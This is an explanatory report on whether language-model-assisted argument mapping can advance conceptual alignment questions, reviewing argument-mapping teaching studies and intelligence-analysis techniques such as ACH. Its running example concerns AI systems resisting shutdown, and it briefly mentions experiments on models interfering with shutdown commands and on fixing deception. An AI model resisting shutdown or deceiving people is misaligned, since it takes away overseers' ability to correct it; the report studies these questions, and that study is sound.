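# Can machine-assisted argument mapping make progress on conceptual alignment problems?

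## Conceptual questions in alignment, and what an argument map is

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of this work consists of experiments on language models, but some consists of arguments about conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal or whether an advanced AI would resist correction. An argument map is a diagram of such reasoning, with lines between claims to show which support or attack which. Teachers of critical thinking have used argument maps for decades. Language models can now help to draw the maps, look for weak points in them and grade the arguments, and the question is whether that help can lead to progress on the conceptual questions in alignment.

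The question matters because AI may soon do much of the research. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on automating the field, sets the goal of building a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust to continue it. For some of the work, this already looks realistic. In 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude look for fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that Claude found fixes for all ten that did not degrade the models' capabilities, and that on deception it closed 85% of the "safety gap", compared with 20% for human researchers. But Anthropic chose these failures partly because many of them have public benchmarks, whose scores show whether a fix has worked.

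No score shows whether someone has understood what a goal is. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts even benchmark design as conceptual work, and thinks conceptual work is harder to automate than experiments because it has no verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that anyone who automated it well would be roughly done with alignment, since the resulting systems could prepare the automation of everything else. But automating it badly could be worse than not automating it if human reviewers miss the errors, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) fear in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*.

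### Which questions are conceptual

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one where people have no realistic access to the right answer and no widely accepted method for reaching it, but can make progress by considering and debating arguments. The rest of this report uses this definition.

The first property rules out mathematics and much of empirical science, however hard the problem. Cooper and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a non-conceptual question. Nobody could answer it at the time, but it counts as non-conceptual because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. The words "realistic access" also matter, because a forecast about the year 2060 has a right answer that nobody can consult in time to act on it.

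Alignment has many questions of this kind. One, raised at a workshop in December 2025 and listed in Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, is whether "agent" is a good abstraction for thinking about AI at all, and if so, what the word means. Another is whether a collection of individually sound test results adds up to an adequate case that a new model is safe. A third, which will serve as the running example under the name "the shutdown argument", is whether advanced AI systems will by default resist attempts to switch them off. Researchers answered a different kind of question, whether training a language model on insecure code makes it misbehave more widely, by training models on such code and observing them.

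A single topic often raises both empirical and conceptual questions. For example, an experiment can measure how often a current model interferes with a shutdown command, but drawing a conclusion about much more capable systems from that frequency requires an argument that the experiment does not supply.

### Carlsmith's division, and an objection to it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a quantity has improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data, but they can test their answers with new experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research they have neither, so they judge the work by thinking and arguing about it, and don't later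 find out whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, conceptual research includes attempts to formalise agency, early proposals for supervising AI through debate, and the original case for worrying about superintelligence.

Automating conceptual work depends on being able to evaluate it. Developers who can tell good output from bad can train a model on that signal, or at least adjust the system until the output improves. If they can't tell, they may reward a model for output that appeals to the judges' biases, or have no idea what to make of what it produces. Carlsmith grants that philosophers agree fairly well on which work is good, much better than they agree on the answers, but still considers the human record of evaluating conceptual work weak.

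Researchers disagree about how much of this work alignment needs. Carlsmith assumes that reaching safe superintelligence requires a good deal of it, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. Carlsmith hopes they can automate the experimental work first and use it to improve evaluation methods. A later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026), discusses the common suspicion that alignment is partly a philosophical problem. Carlsmith accepts some versions of this idea and rejects others, including the claim that developers must build AIs that could be trusted as dictators of the universe.

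A reader who replied to the 2025 essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. The reader had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found about one millisecond in some sources and about ten in others. Repeating both experiments would only have reproduced both numbers. The reader thought the shorter figure probably measured how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between nerve cells, and that the experimenters had wrongly assumed that reabsorption cleared it. Noticing that an experiment does not measure what its designers think it measures is conceptual work.

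Carlsmith answered that research counts as conceptual because of how it is evaluated, not because of the kind of thinking that produces it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test it, so it is not conceptual research in this sense. Likewise, once somebody has suggested that the shorter figure measures drift, an experiment can probably check the suggestion. This seems a sufficient defence of the definition, but the reader's reply is harder to dismiss. If an AI reports a conceptual gap in a paper, a person can usually verify it, but if the AI reports no gap, there is nothing to verify. Carlsmith thought that research on AI capabilities faces much the same difficulty, which may be true but does not remove it. Argument maps have this problem too, because a reviewer can inspect every box on the map but not an objection that nobody thought to include.

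### The map itself

Davies, Barnett and van Gelder describe the usual conventions in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*. The main conclusion goes at the top. Each claim gets its own box and is written as a single complete sentence that someone could accept or deny. Lines between the boxes replace words like "because" and "therefore", so no box contains any reasoning. A very simple version of the shutdown argument needs three boxes.

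```
                 +-----------------------------+
                 | Advanced AI systems will    |
                 | by default resist shutdown. |
                 +-----------------------------+
                                |
                            supports
                                |
              +-----------------+----------------+
              |                                  |
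+--------------------------+    +--------------------------------+
| Advanced AI systems will |    | Systems that pursue goals will |
| pursue goals.            |    | by default resist shutdown.    |
+--------------------------+    +--------------------------------+
```

The two lower boxes are premises, and neither gives a reason to believe the conclusion at the top without the other. An argument unit is a target claim together with the premises that jointly support or attack it, and larger maps stack many of these units on one another. Somebody might add a unit below the right-hand premise, arguing that a system cannot reach its goals once it is off. Somebody else might object to the same premise on the grounds that a system could have goals and still leave the decision about shutdown to its operators. If the objection succeeds, this argument fails, but a separate argument for the same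 conclusion elsewhere on the map would be unaffected.

People often confuse argument maps with other diagrams. *Concept mapping, mind mapping and argument mapping* (Davies, 2010) compares them with mind maps and concept maps. A mind map records associations, so "shutdown" might sit next to "off switch" and "science fiction" without any claim about them. A concept map shows how things relate, for instance that operators control a switch. Of the three, only an argument map uses lines to show that one claim is a reason for or against another.

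A table of pros and cons lists reasons but doesn't show which premises depend on each other or which claim an objection targets. It also makes it easy to judge a question by counting reasons. Davies and colleagues report that students who meet a range of reasons in prose often tally the bad ones and decide against the side that made the most outrageous mistakes. This is an error because the side with the worst arguments may also have the one conclusive argument.

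A formal proof is much stricter than an argument map. Every step in a proof follows by a stated rule, and a computer can check it. A line in an argument map records only that somebody thinks the premises support the claim, whether strongly or only slightly, and the sentences stay in ordinary language with its ambiguities. The map's branches end in claims that the people involved accept for now, such as an expert's opinion or a published statistic, rather than in axioms, and anyone may reopen those claims. This looseness is partly an advantage for conceptual questions, since a proof about "goals" would need a definition of the word, and the definition is among the things in dispute.

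### What a machine can contribute

The classroom software that Davies and colleagues describe draws boxes and lines. It does not analyse a text or check whether an argument is valid, and students can put complete nonsense in the boxes. A language model can also pick out the claims in an essay and propose how they connect. It can suggest objections, counterexamples and unstated premises, and it can score how well an argument unit or an objection holds up. A model used for scoring is called a judge model.

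Cooper and colleagues think grading is feasible even though nobody knows the right answers, because arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially in context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and Bob replies that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this objection is sensible, and that it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had restricted the theory to finite cases. A map supplies this context by showing which claim the objection is against and how people have already replied to it.

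Their approach also assumes that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues point out that people construct and weigh arguments when they want to settle a philosophical view. This is suggestive but weak support, because a person could grade forty objections to the shutdown argument correctly and be no closer to knowing whether its conclusion is true.

### What would count as progress

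Philosophers have the same worry about their whole subject. In his 2015 article "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?", David Chalmers proposed that one marker of progress is experts coming to agree on the big questions. Philosophy does poorly by this marker. *The P Word*, a reply to Chalmers in Philosophy Now, uses the philosophy of mind as its example. Physicalists, who nowadays tend to hold that consciousness is identical to brain activity, still disagree with their opponents centuries after Hobbes and Descartes. Physicists also disagree about questions at the frontier of their field, but they have a large body of settled theory.

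The critic in Philosophy Now adds that consensus would not be enough. A majority of philosophers currently accept physicalism, but both Chalmers and the critic think it is probably wrong. This is consistent with Chalmers's complaint that philosophers have failed to converge on the truth, but it counts against using agreement to measure progress, because on a conceptual question nobody can check whether the experts have converged on the truth or on a shared mistake. If ten alignment researchers all agreed after reading a map, that alone would not be progress.

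Others look for progress on smaller questions. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes how philosophers, like scientists, have broken their classic questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, while many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical belief on an expert's word. This combination is odd, because dividing the labour helps only if people build on one another's results.

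Four signs of progress can be used without consensus. One is that people may find a crux, a premise that would change their verdict if they changed their minds about it. The dispute over physicalism, for example, depends heavily on whether a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness is really possible, or only imaginable. Another is that someone may find a sound new objection or distinction. The trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, did this for the debate on consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. It supplied cases in which most people's moral reactions seem to depend on something else as well. People must still judge whether a crux is genuine or an objection is sound.

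Someone may also settle a sub-question. Deciding which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual problem, but it includes the mathematical question of whether a given list of properties is consistent. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no ranked voting rule for three or more options can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. People still disagree about which condition to give up, but no one needs to keep looking for a rule that meets them all.

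The last mark is a measurable improvement in people's judgement. Carlsmith suggests testing for this in philosophy by planting subtle mistakes in arguments, finding people who fail to notice them, and seeing whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. The same test would work for a map. The experimenters know where the mistakes are, so they can score the result without first settling the philosophical question. However, they can only plant the kinds of mistake they already know how to recognise.

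## What teaching studies show about argument mapping

Students who spend a semester making argument maps usually score better on reasoning tests afterwards. In the most intensive courses, their gains are roughly twice the average gain from critical-thinking teaching. It is much less clear that the diagrams cause the gains, because these courses also give students unusual amounts of practice and feedback.

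### How a study measures the gain

Most of these studies test students at the start of a course and again at the end, usually with the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions on what claims mean, how good arguments are and what follows from given information. To compare results across different tests, researchers calculate an effect size, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009), in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*, put the standard deviation of the California test at 4.45 questions. A class whose average rises from 18 correct answers to 20 therefore has an effect size of 2 ÷ 4.45, or 0.45. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

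A gain of this kind does not show that the course caused it. Students may do better because they are a term older, because of their other courses, or because they have seen the test before. A comparison group of similar students who take both tests but not the course helps to rule out these other explanations. Ideally the researchers assign students to the groups at random. If they can't, the study is a quasi-experiment, and the groups may differ in ways that affect the scores. According to *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015), nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with an otherwise similar course without maps.

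### Large gains at Melbourne and Princeton

Van Gelder and colleagues at the University of Melbourne began building a course around mapping software in the late 1990s. Their students' scores on the California test rose by just under four questions, or about 20%, an effect size of 0.87. The study had no comparison group. Van Gelder later pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States, many of them unpublished, and found an average effect of about 0.7. The fifteen "high-intensity" courses, which had mapping at their centre, plenty of homework and skilled instructors, averaged 0.85. Students gain about 0.11 over a semester at university anyway, according to another meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that van Gelder used. Subtracting that gain leaves roughly 0.6 for all the courses and 0.7 for the intensive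 ones.

Some of this may be due to the test. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the two versions of the California test are not equivalent and share some identical or barely altered questions. It also cites studies in which students took both that test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large. If the same ratio held at Melbourne, the effect there would be about 0.3 instead of 0.87.

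Cullen and colleagues therefore used the LSAT questions for their study. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in classes of fifteen, each with three instructors. They mapped excerpts from philosophy papers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", first in groups of two or three and then in weekly problem sets. The course was designed to give them at least ten hours of practice a week, and they received written feedback on every problem set. The comparison group was 56 other first-years, mainly students who had wanted to take the seminar but had not gotten a place. By the end, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly than at the start, while the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The effect size was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

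The team also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from a philosophy lecture course, on the same readings and topics. The grader knew neither who had written each essay nor what the study was about. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, and the clearest difference was in how well the writers understood the arguments. Writing an essay is closer to conceptual work than taking a multiple-choice test, but 15 seminar essays and one grader provide limited evidence.

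The seminar students had started with lower scores, 15.9 against 17.4, so they had more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduces their advantage from about two questions to 1.5. *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, a reanalysis of the data by Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, used several methods to compare similar students and estimated the advantage at between 1.38 and 1.66 questions. But they also calculated that the result could be spurious if some unrecorded trait made students 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar. They suggest that students who felt weak at logic may have been keener to enrol and may also have had more to gain. The comparison group was recruited from people who had wanted a place, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

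The Princeton result and the adjusted figure for intensive mapping courses are both more than twice the average effect of teaching critical thinking by any method. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, a summary for teachers, describes a meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues (2015) that put this average at 0.30, across 341 results from the better-designed studies. With an effect of that size, a student who received the teaching had about a 60% chance of outscoring one who did not. A review chapter, *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, reports that the largest improvements came mainly from courses built on computer-assisted mapping.

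But 0.30 is probably too low a comparison for a course like Princeton's, because it averages everything from one-hour sessions to courses longer than a semester. Abrami and colleagues found an average of 0.57 in the 19 studies that combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring. The Princeton seminar had a lot of discussion and mentoring, and 0.57 is well within the uncertainty around its 0.71.

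### Smaller gains elsewhere

Butchart and colleagues taught much the same critical-thinking course at Monash University in five successive semesters from 2004 to 2006, changing the method each time. They used the California test throughout.

| Method | Students | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Maps with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
| Maps without automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Peer instruction, without special mapping exercises | 40 | 0.40 |
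| Exercises in looking for evidence against one's own view | 49 | 0.14 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |

Students who made maps without automatic feedback gained hardly more than students on the standard course, although they used the same software as the Melbourne students. Peer instruction, in which students vote on the answer to a lecturer's question, try to convince a neighbour, and then vote again, did nearly as well as the best mapping course. Butchart and colleagues acknowledge that the classes were too small to show that any one method was better than another.

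An online course at Galway in Ireland had a mostly null result. Dwyer (2011), in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, compared 43 students who took six weeks of lessons and exercises based on maps with 31 who took no course. The test included open-ended questions about everyday situations. The mapping group had the higher overall score at the end, which Dwyer counts in favour of the training. But that group had started higher, and it gained about 12 points while the comparison group gained 11. The mapping students improved significantly more only on the part of the test that covers argument analysis. Only 74 of the 247 students who had expressed interest finished the study.

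Better argument skills also do not seem to bring better knowledge of the subject under discussion. Clearing House Unterricht's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students’ argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* summarises a meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer (2014) of twelve experiments with 1,235 learners. Students argued with each other on a computer using software that structured the discussion, while comparison groups had no such support. The software had an effect size of 0.39 on argument skill and 0.00 on subject knowledge. Maps had an effect of only 0.17 on argument skill in two studies, which was not statistically significant. Scripts that told students who should argue what, and when, had an effect of 0.91 in five studies.

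Ricco's more recent review in *Argumentative Reasoning* (2025) finds compelling evidence that people who argue well also learn more, for instance in science. This is an association, and people may come to argue well through natural development as well as training, so it doesn't overturn Wecker and Fischer's estimate of zero.

The evidence on mapping has grown since these studies, but not improved much. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of mapping and similar tools in higher education, found in a February 2024 search. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies measured success in such different ways, from standard tests to course grades, that the reviewers did not calculate an average effect. The reviewers thought the tools were likely to work in limited, controlled teaching settings and called for larger and more rigorous studies.

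### The diagram or the practice?

Van Gelder attributes the weak results to other teachers who try to replicate the Melbourne gains with argument maps but without a lot of practice, which he calls the most important ingredient in a blog post complaining about this. He thinks reasoning improves like any other skill, through many hours of well-designed exercises, and that maps make those hours more productive. His team calls the method LAMP, for "Lots of Argument Mapping Practice", and he predicts that students who do little practice will gain little.

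Some evidence supports this. Students at Monash spent five to seven hours on the exercises with automatic feedback, while students at Melbourne spent about ten hours on theirs. Melbourne students who practised longer also tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.31. This modest correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in gains, and keen students may both practise more and learn more. In Dwyer's online course, the 19 students who completed at least half the exercises did not do reliably better overall than the 24 who completed fewer, though both groups were small.

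The reply also makes the method hard to refute, because a critic can't be sure that a failed replication counts unless someone says in advance how many hours of practice are enough. The successful courses don't show how many that is either. Princeton students were meant to practise for as many hours in a week as Melbourne students spent on the software in a semester, and their effect size was no larger, although they took a different test.

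If practice matters most, students might learn just as much without diagrams. Dwyer tested this at Galway by randomly assigning 101 students to two versions of a six-week course. One version set out arguments as maps and the other as outlines, which are hierarchical lists of claims with the reasons and objections marked. Both used the same script for the recorded lectures and the same content for the exercises. At the end, Dwyer found no significant difference on any part of the California test. In Dwyer's earlier experiments, students who built maps or outlines remembered more of an argument straight afterwards than students who summarised it in prose, but maps were no better than outlines.

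This trial is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is weak. Dwyer had wanted about 40 students in each group, but only 81 finished, including a non-randomised comparison group that took no course, so a moderate advantage for maps could easily have gone unnoticed. The course had only twelve hours of classes and little individual feedback, so van Gelder could reasonably say that it did not test his method. Neither group that took the course did significantly better overall than the students who took no course, so both treatments may have been too weak to show much.

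The trial also doesn't show whether making an argument's structure explicit helps, because outlines do that too. If students benefit mainly from having to decide which claim supports which, a machine that produces a well-labelled outline might be as useful as one that draws a diagram. A guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *An accessible and user friendly argument mapping app* (2023), cites a finding by Eftekhari and colleagues (2016) that mapping with software works better than mapping with pencil and paper, but this doesn't help settle the matter because both groups drew maps.

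Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching, because the comparison students had no training in argument analysis. When they published, they were running laboratory experiments that gave one group diagrams and the other a matching prose description.

Van der Brugge, a co-author of that paper, reviewed the mixed results of a later Melbourne project in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018) and concluded that maps probably work by helping teachers to teach. This seems the most plausible explanation. A student who misreads a philosophy paper can hide the misunderstanding in a vague essay, perhaps without noticing it. If the same student draws a map that shows two premises as separate reasons when neither supports the conclusion without the other, an instructor can see the mistake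 and correct it. If so, the map does help, but much of its value depends on someone competent looking at it.

### From test questions to open questions

That is a problem for conceptual questions, because there may be nobody who can say with authority that a map is right. The Monash software could give instant feedback only because a lecturer had already entered the correct map. At Melbourne, students checked their work against model answers. But there is often more than one good way to map an argument, and Butchart and colleagues note that students may not be able to tell which differences from the model answer matter.

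The tests also have answer keys. An LSAT-style question about the shutdown argument might ask which of five statements would weaken it most, with the correct answer supplied by the test-writer. A researcher working on the argument has to come up with such a statement and then convince colleagues that it weakens the argument. None of these studies measured whether mapping helps people find a new objection or a crux.

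The subjects were also mostly undergraduates, many of them in their first year. Alignment researchers have presumably learned to tell a premise from a conclusion, so they may have less to gain. But van Gelder reports that even philosophers can find it surprisingly difficult to map a short text. The studies also mostly tested students on new problems, without a map, to see whether their reasoning had improved. Researchers could keep the map in view while working on the question, which might help even if they learned nothing that carried over to other problems.

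The test closest to open questions in these studies is one of "reflective judgement", which Dwyer gave in the trial of maps and outlines. Students wrote answers to seven questions about real-world problems, and trained scorers rated how complex the reasoning was. Dwyer found no effect of either course, immediately or six months later. *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2015), a later article on what appears to be the same trial, divides the students by how inclined they were to think critically. With map training, the less inclined students improved and the more inclined ones got worse. The 81 students were split into six groups of about 14, so this may well be noise, but researchers who choose to work on conceptual questions would presumably resemble the students who got worse. The scores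 also measure only how complex an answer is, so a complex answer that rests on a bad argument can still score well.

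## What intelligence analysis shows about structured techniques

Intelligence analysts resemble alignment researchers more than first-year students do, because they work professionally on ambiguous questions. For decades, their agencies have taught them structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures for setting out and testing reasoning. The best-studied technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), has mostly failed to improve analysts' conclusions in controlled experiments. It may help in other ways, such as by prompting analysts to consider more possibilities, but the evidence for that is limited.

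Structured techniques were optional at first. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), this changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which led to reviews of what the agencies had gotten wrong. A 2004 US law then required analysts to use the techniques, but many still didn't. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation, surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and one in three said they never used them.

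### How ACH works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed ACH for particularly difficult problems. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles written for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a common bad habit. Analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. They often fail to notice that the same evidence would fit other answers too. ACH has eight steps:

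1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that is missing but should be there if the hypothesis were true.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
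4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and rank the hypotheses, trying to disprove them rather than prove them.
6. Check how much the ranking depends on a few pieces of evidence that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

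Step 3 is meant to show which evidence is diagnostic, meaning that it helps analysts choose between hypotheses. A high temperature is evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to help a doctor decide which illness the patient has.

Step 5 is the controversial one. Heuer held that the hypothesis with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely. Marks in favour count for much less, because anyone can list plenty of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis. Analysts now learn to score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. Heuer called the ranking rough and told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the table.

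### Where ACH departs from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the evidence. The rule multiplies each prior by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a country is massing troops near a border, and past experience suggests a 90% chance that this is an exercise and a 10% chance that the country is preparing to attack. An analyst then learns that the troops are setting up field hospitals. The chance of seeing this is 40% in an exercise and 80% before an attack.

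| | Exercise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of field hospitals | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Prior × probability of field hospitals | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 82% | 18% |
| ACH score | −1 | 0 |

Field hospitals would be somewhat surprising in an exercise, so an analyst using ACH gives the exercise hypothesis a −1. The attack hypothesis gets no negative score and therefore ranks first. But out of 100 build-ups like this one, 36 would be exercises with field hospitals and only 8 would be attacks with them, so by Bayes' rule the probability of an exercise is still 36 ÷ (36 + 8), or about 82%. The hospitals do make an attack more likely than before, but it would take four independent pieces of evidence this strong to make an attack more likely than an exercise, whereas ACH ranks the attack first after only one.

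A defender of the method could reply that the analyst should have included the past experience in the table, since Heuer's definition of evidence is broad enough to allow it. But the method has no rule for whether to score it −1 against an attack, which would produce a tie, or −2, which would make the exercise the leading hypothesis again.

ACH also discards evidence in favour of a hypothesis. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins, although almost nothing supports it. The result can also depend on how readily an analyst uses the −2. Suppose five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A, for a total of −5, and three count more strongly against B. An analyst who scores each of those three as −2 will rank A first. Another analyst who agrees about the evidence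 but reserves −2 for extreme cases will score them as −1 and rank B first.

### A trial with 50 analysts

These flaws might not matter much if analysts used the table sensibly. The most informative test involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. The experimenters randomly chose half to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it on a problem, while the other half worked on the same problem however they liked. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written work, and Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities they gave.

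The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which of those features the man had. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
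| Picked the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how diagnostic the features were | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Average error in probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

Neither group did well, since guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time. An error of 0.26 means the probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points. Random numbers would have had an error of 0.33. The analysts without ACH had slightly smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

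ACH did help analysts judge how useful each feature was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use ACH. But this did not make their final probabilities more accurate. In the group without ACH, analysts who rated the features well also tended to give better probabilities, while in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH gets analysts to think carefully about each piece of evidence, but then gives them only a crude sum for combining those judgments into a verdict.

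The trial is weaker evidence of how ACH would perform if people followed it exactly. Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 ACH analysts relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as the method requires, and 19 counted evidence on both sides. The problem was also hard for ACH because the tribes differed so much in size. Without the population shares, the features would make the Acanda, the smallest tribe, the most likely answer, slightly ahead of the Conda. ACH might do better when the hypotheses start out about equally likely.

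### Recalibrating and averaging

Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. The man had to belong to exactly one of the four tribes, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The researchers changed each analyst's numbers as little as possible to reach that total. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This recalibration reduced the average error for all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all the analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people.

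These gains are less impressive than they sound. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.13, which is lower than the typical analyst's error even after recalibration. Random numbers improved about as much as the analysts' answers, because both steps pull extreme numbers towards the middle. However, averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, but did not improve the ranking in the random numbers. This suggests that the analysts together had some useful information that was hard to see in any one person's answers.

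### Other experiments

Some earlier verdicts on ACH were favourable. In a 2000 paper described by the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* rated the evidence for ACH as moderate to strong. But the early experiments were small. One from 2008, with 24 participants, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only in people with no experience of analysis.

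*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit for judgement and may harm it, although parts of it might help. Mandel co-wrote this review and both papers on the 50 analysts, so it is not an independent check on them. But a different team ran a trial with 191 law students and also found no benefit. Students who had learned ACH judged a suspect's guilt no differently from students who had only read about cognitive bias, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

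One objection to the tribes experiment is that real evidence is much less reliable. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 participants evidence that varied in trustworthiness. The 2024 review took this experiment into account and still found little or no benefit overall.

Even the layout of the table may be a poor choice. In an experiment published in 2024, 161 staff and students at a British university each saw the same evidence in one of three formats: the usual ACH table, a table with the hypotheses down the side instead, or ordinary text. The researchers designed one problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who also considered the evidence against would choose the other. Most people who saw the ACH table or the text chose the first hypothesis, while most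 who saw the turned table chose the second. All three groups were about equally good at taking the credibility of the evidence into account.

The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, and 66% of them weighed evidence on both sides without any training in ACH. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. If this is typical, most analysts don't have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides also adjusted for how credible the evidence was. Only a third of those who looked just at evidence against a hypothesis did so, but that group had only about nine people.

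A less rigid procedure may work better. The developers of TRACE, a web application for analysts, compared unaided reasoning with two techniques, one with a fixed order of steps and their own, which let people move between steps freely. The flexible technique produced the best reasoning. This is encouraging because the experiment graded the quality of the reasoning, which is closer to what matters for conceptual questions than picking the right tribe. But the developers were testing their own product, and the participants were American graduates recruited online rather than professional analysts.

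Two simpler techniques, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, also have better evidence behind them. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against the group's preferred conclusion. A 2023 review found empirical support for both techniques but not for ACH. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* also found support for both, along with evidence that meeting face to face makes people less creative, which counts against Heuer's advice to begin with a group discussion. People would probably do better to write down their hypotheses separately and then compare them.

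### Language models that use the techniques

A language model can fill in a large table even when the work is tedious, so it might follow these procedures more faithfully than the British analysts did. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the procedures help. They used a model to rewrite 988 documents, such as research papers and accident reports, without their conclusions. Fifteen language models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. In one condition, the models answered directly. In the other, they could choose from 12 procedures adapted from a standard handbook of structured techniques, including ACH and brainstorming, and apply several in a row.

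A judge model compared the resulting sets of hypotheses in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest, by nearly 60. For comparison, more than 360 points separated the best model from the worst when they answered directly. Across all fifteen models, how well a model did without the techniques was barely related to how much they helped it.

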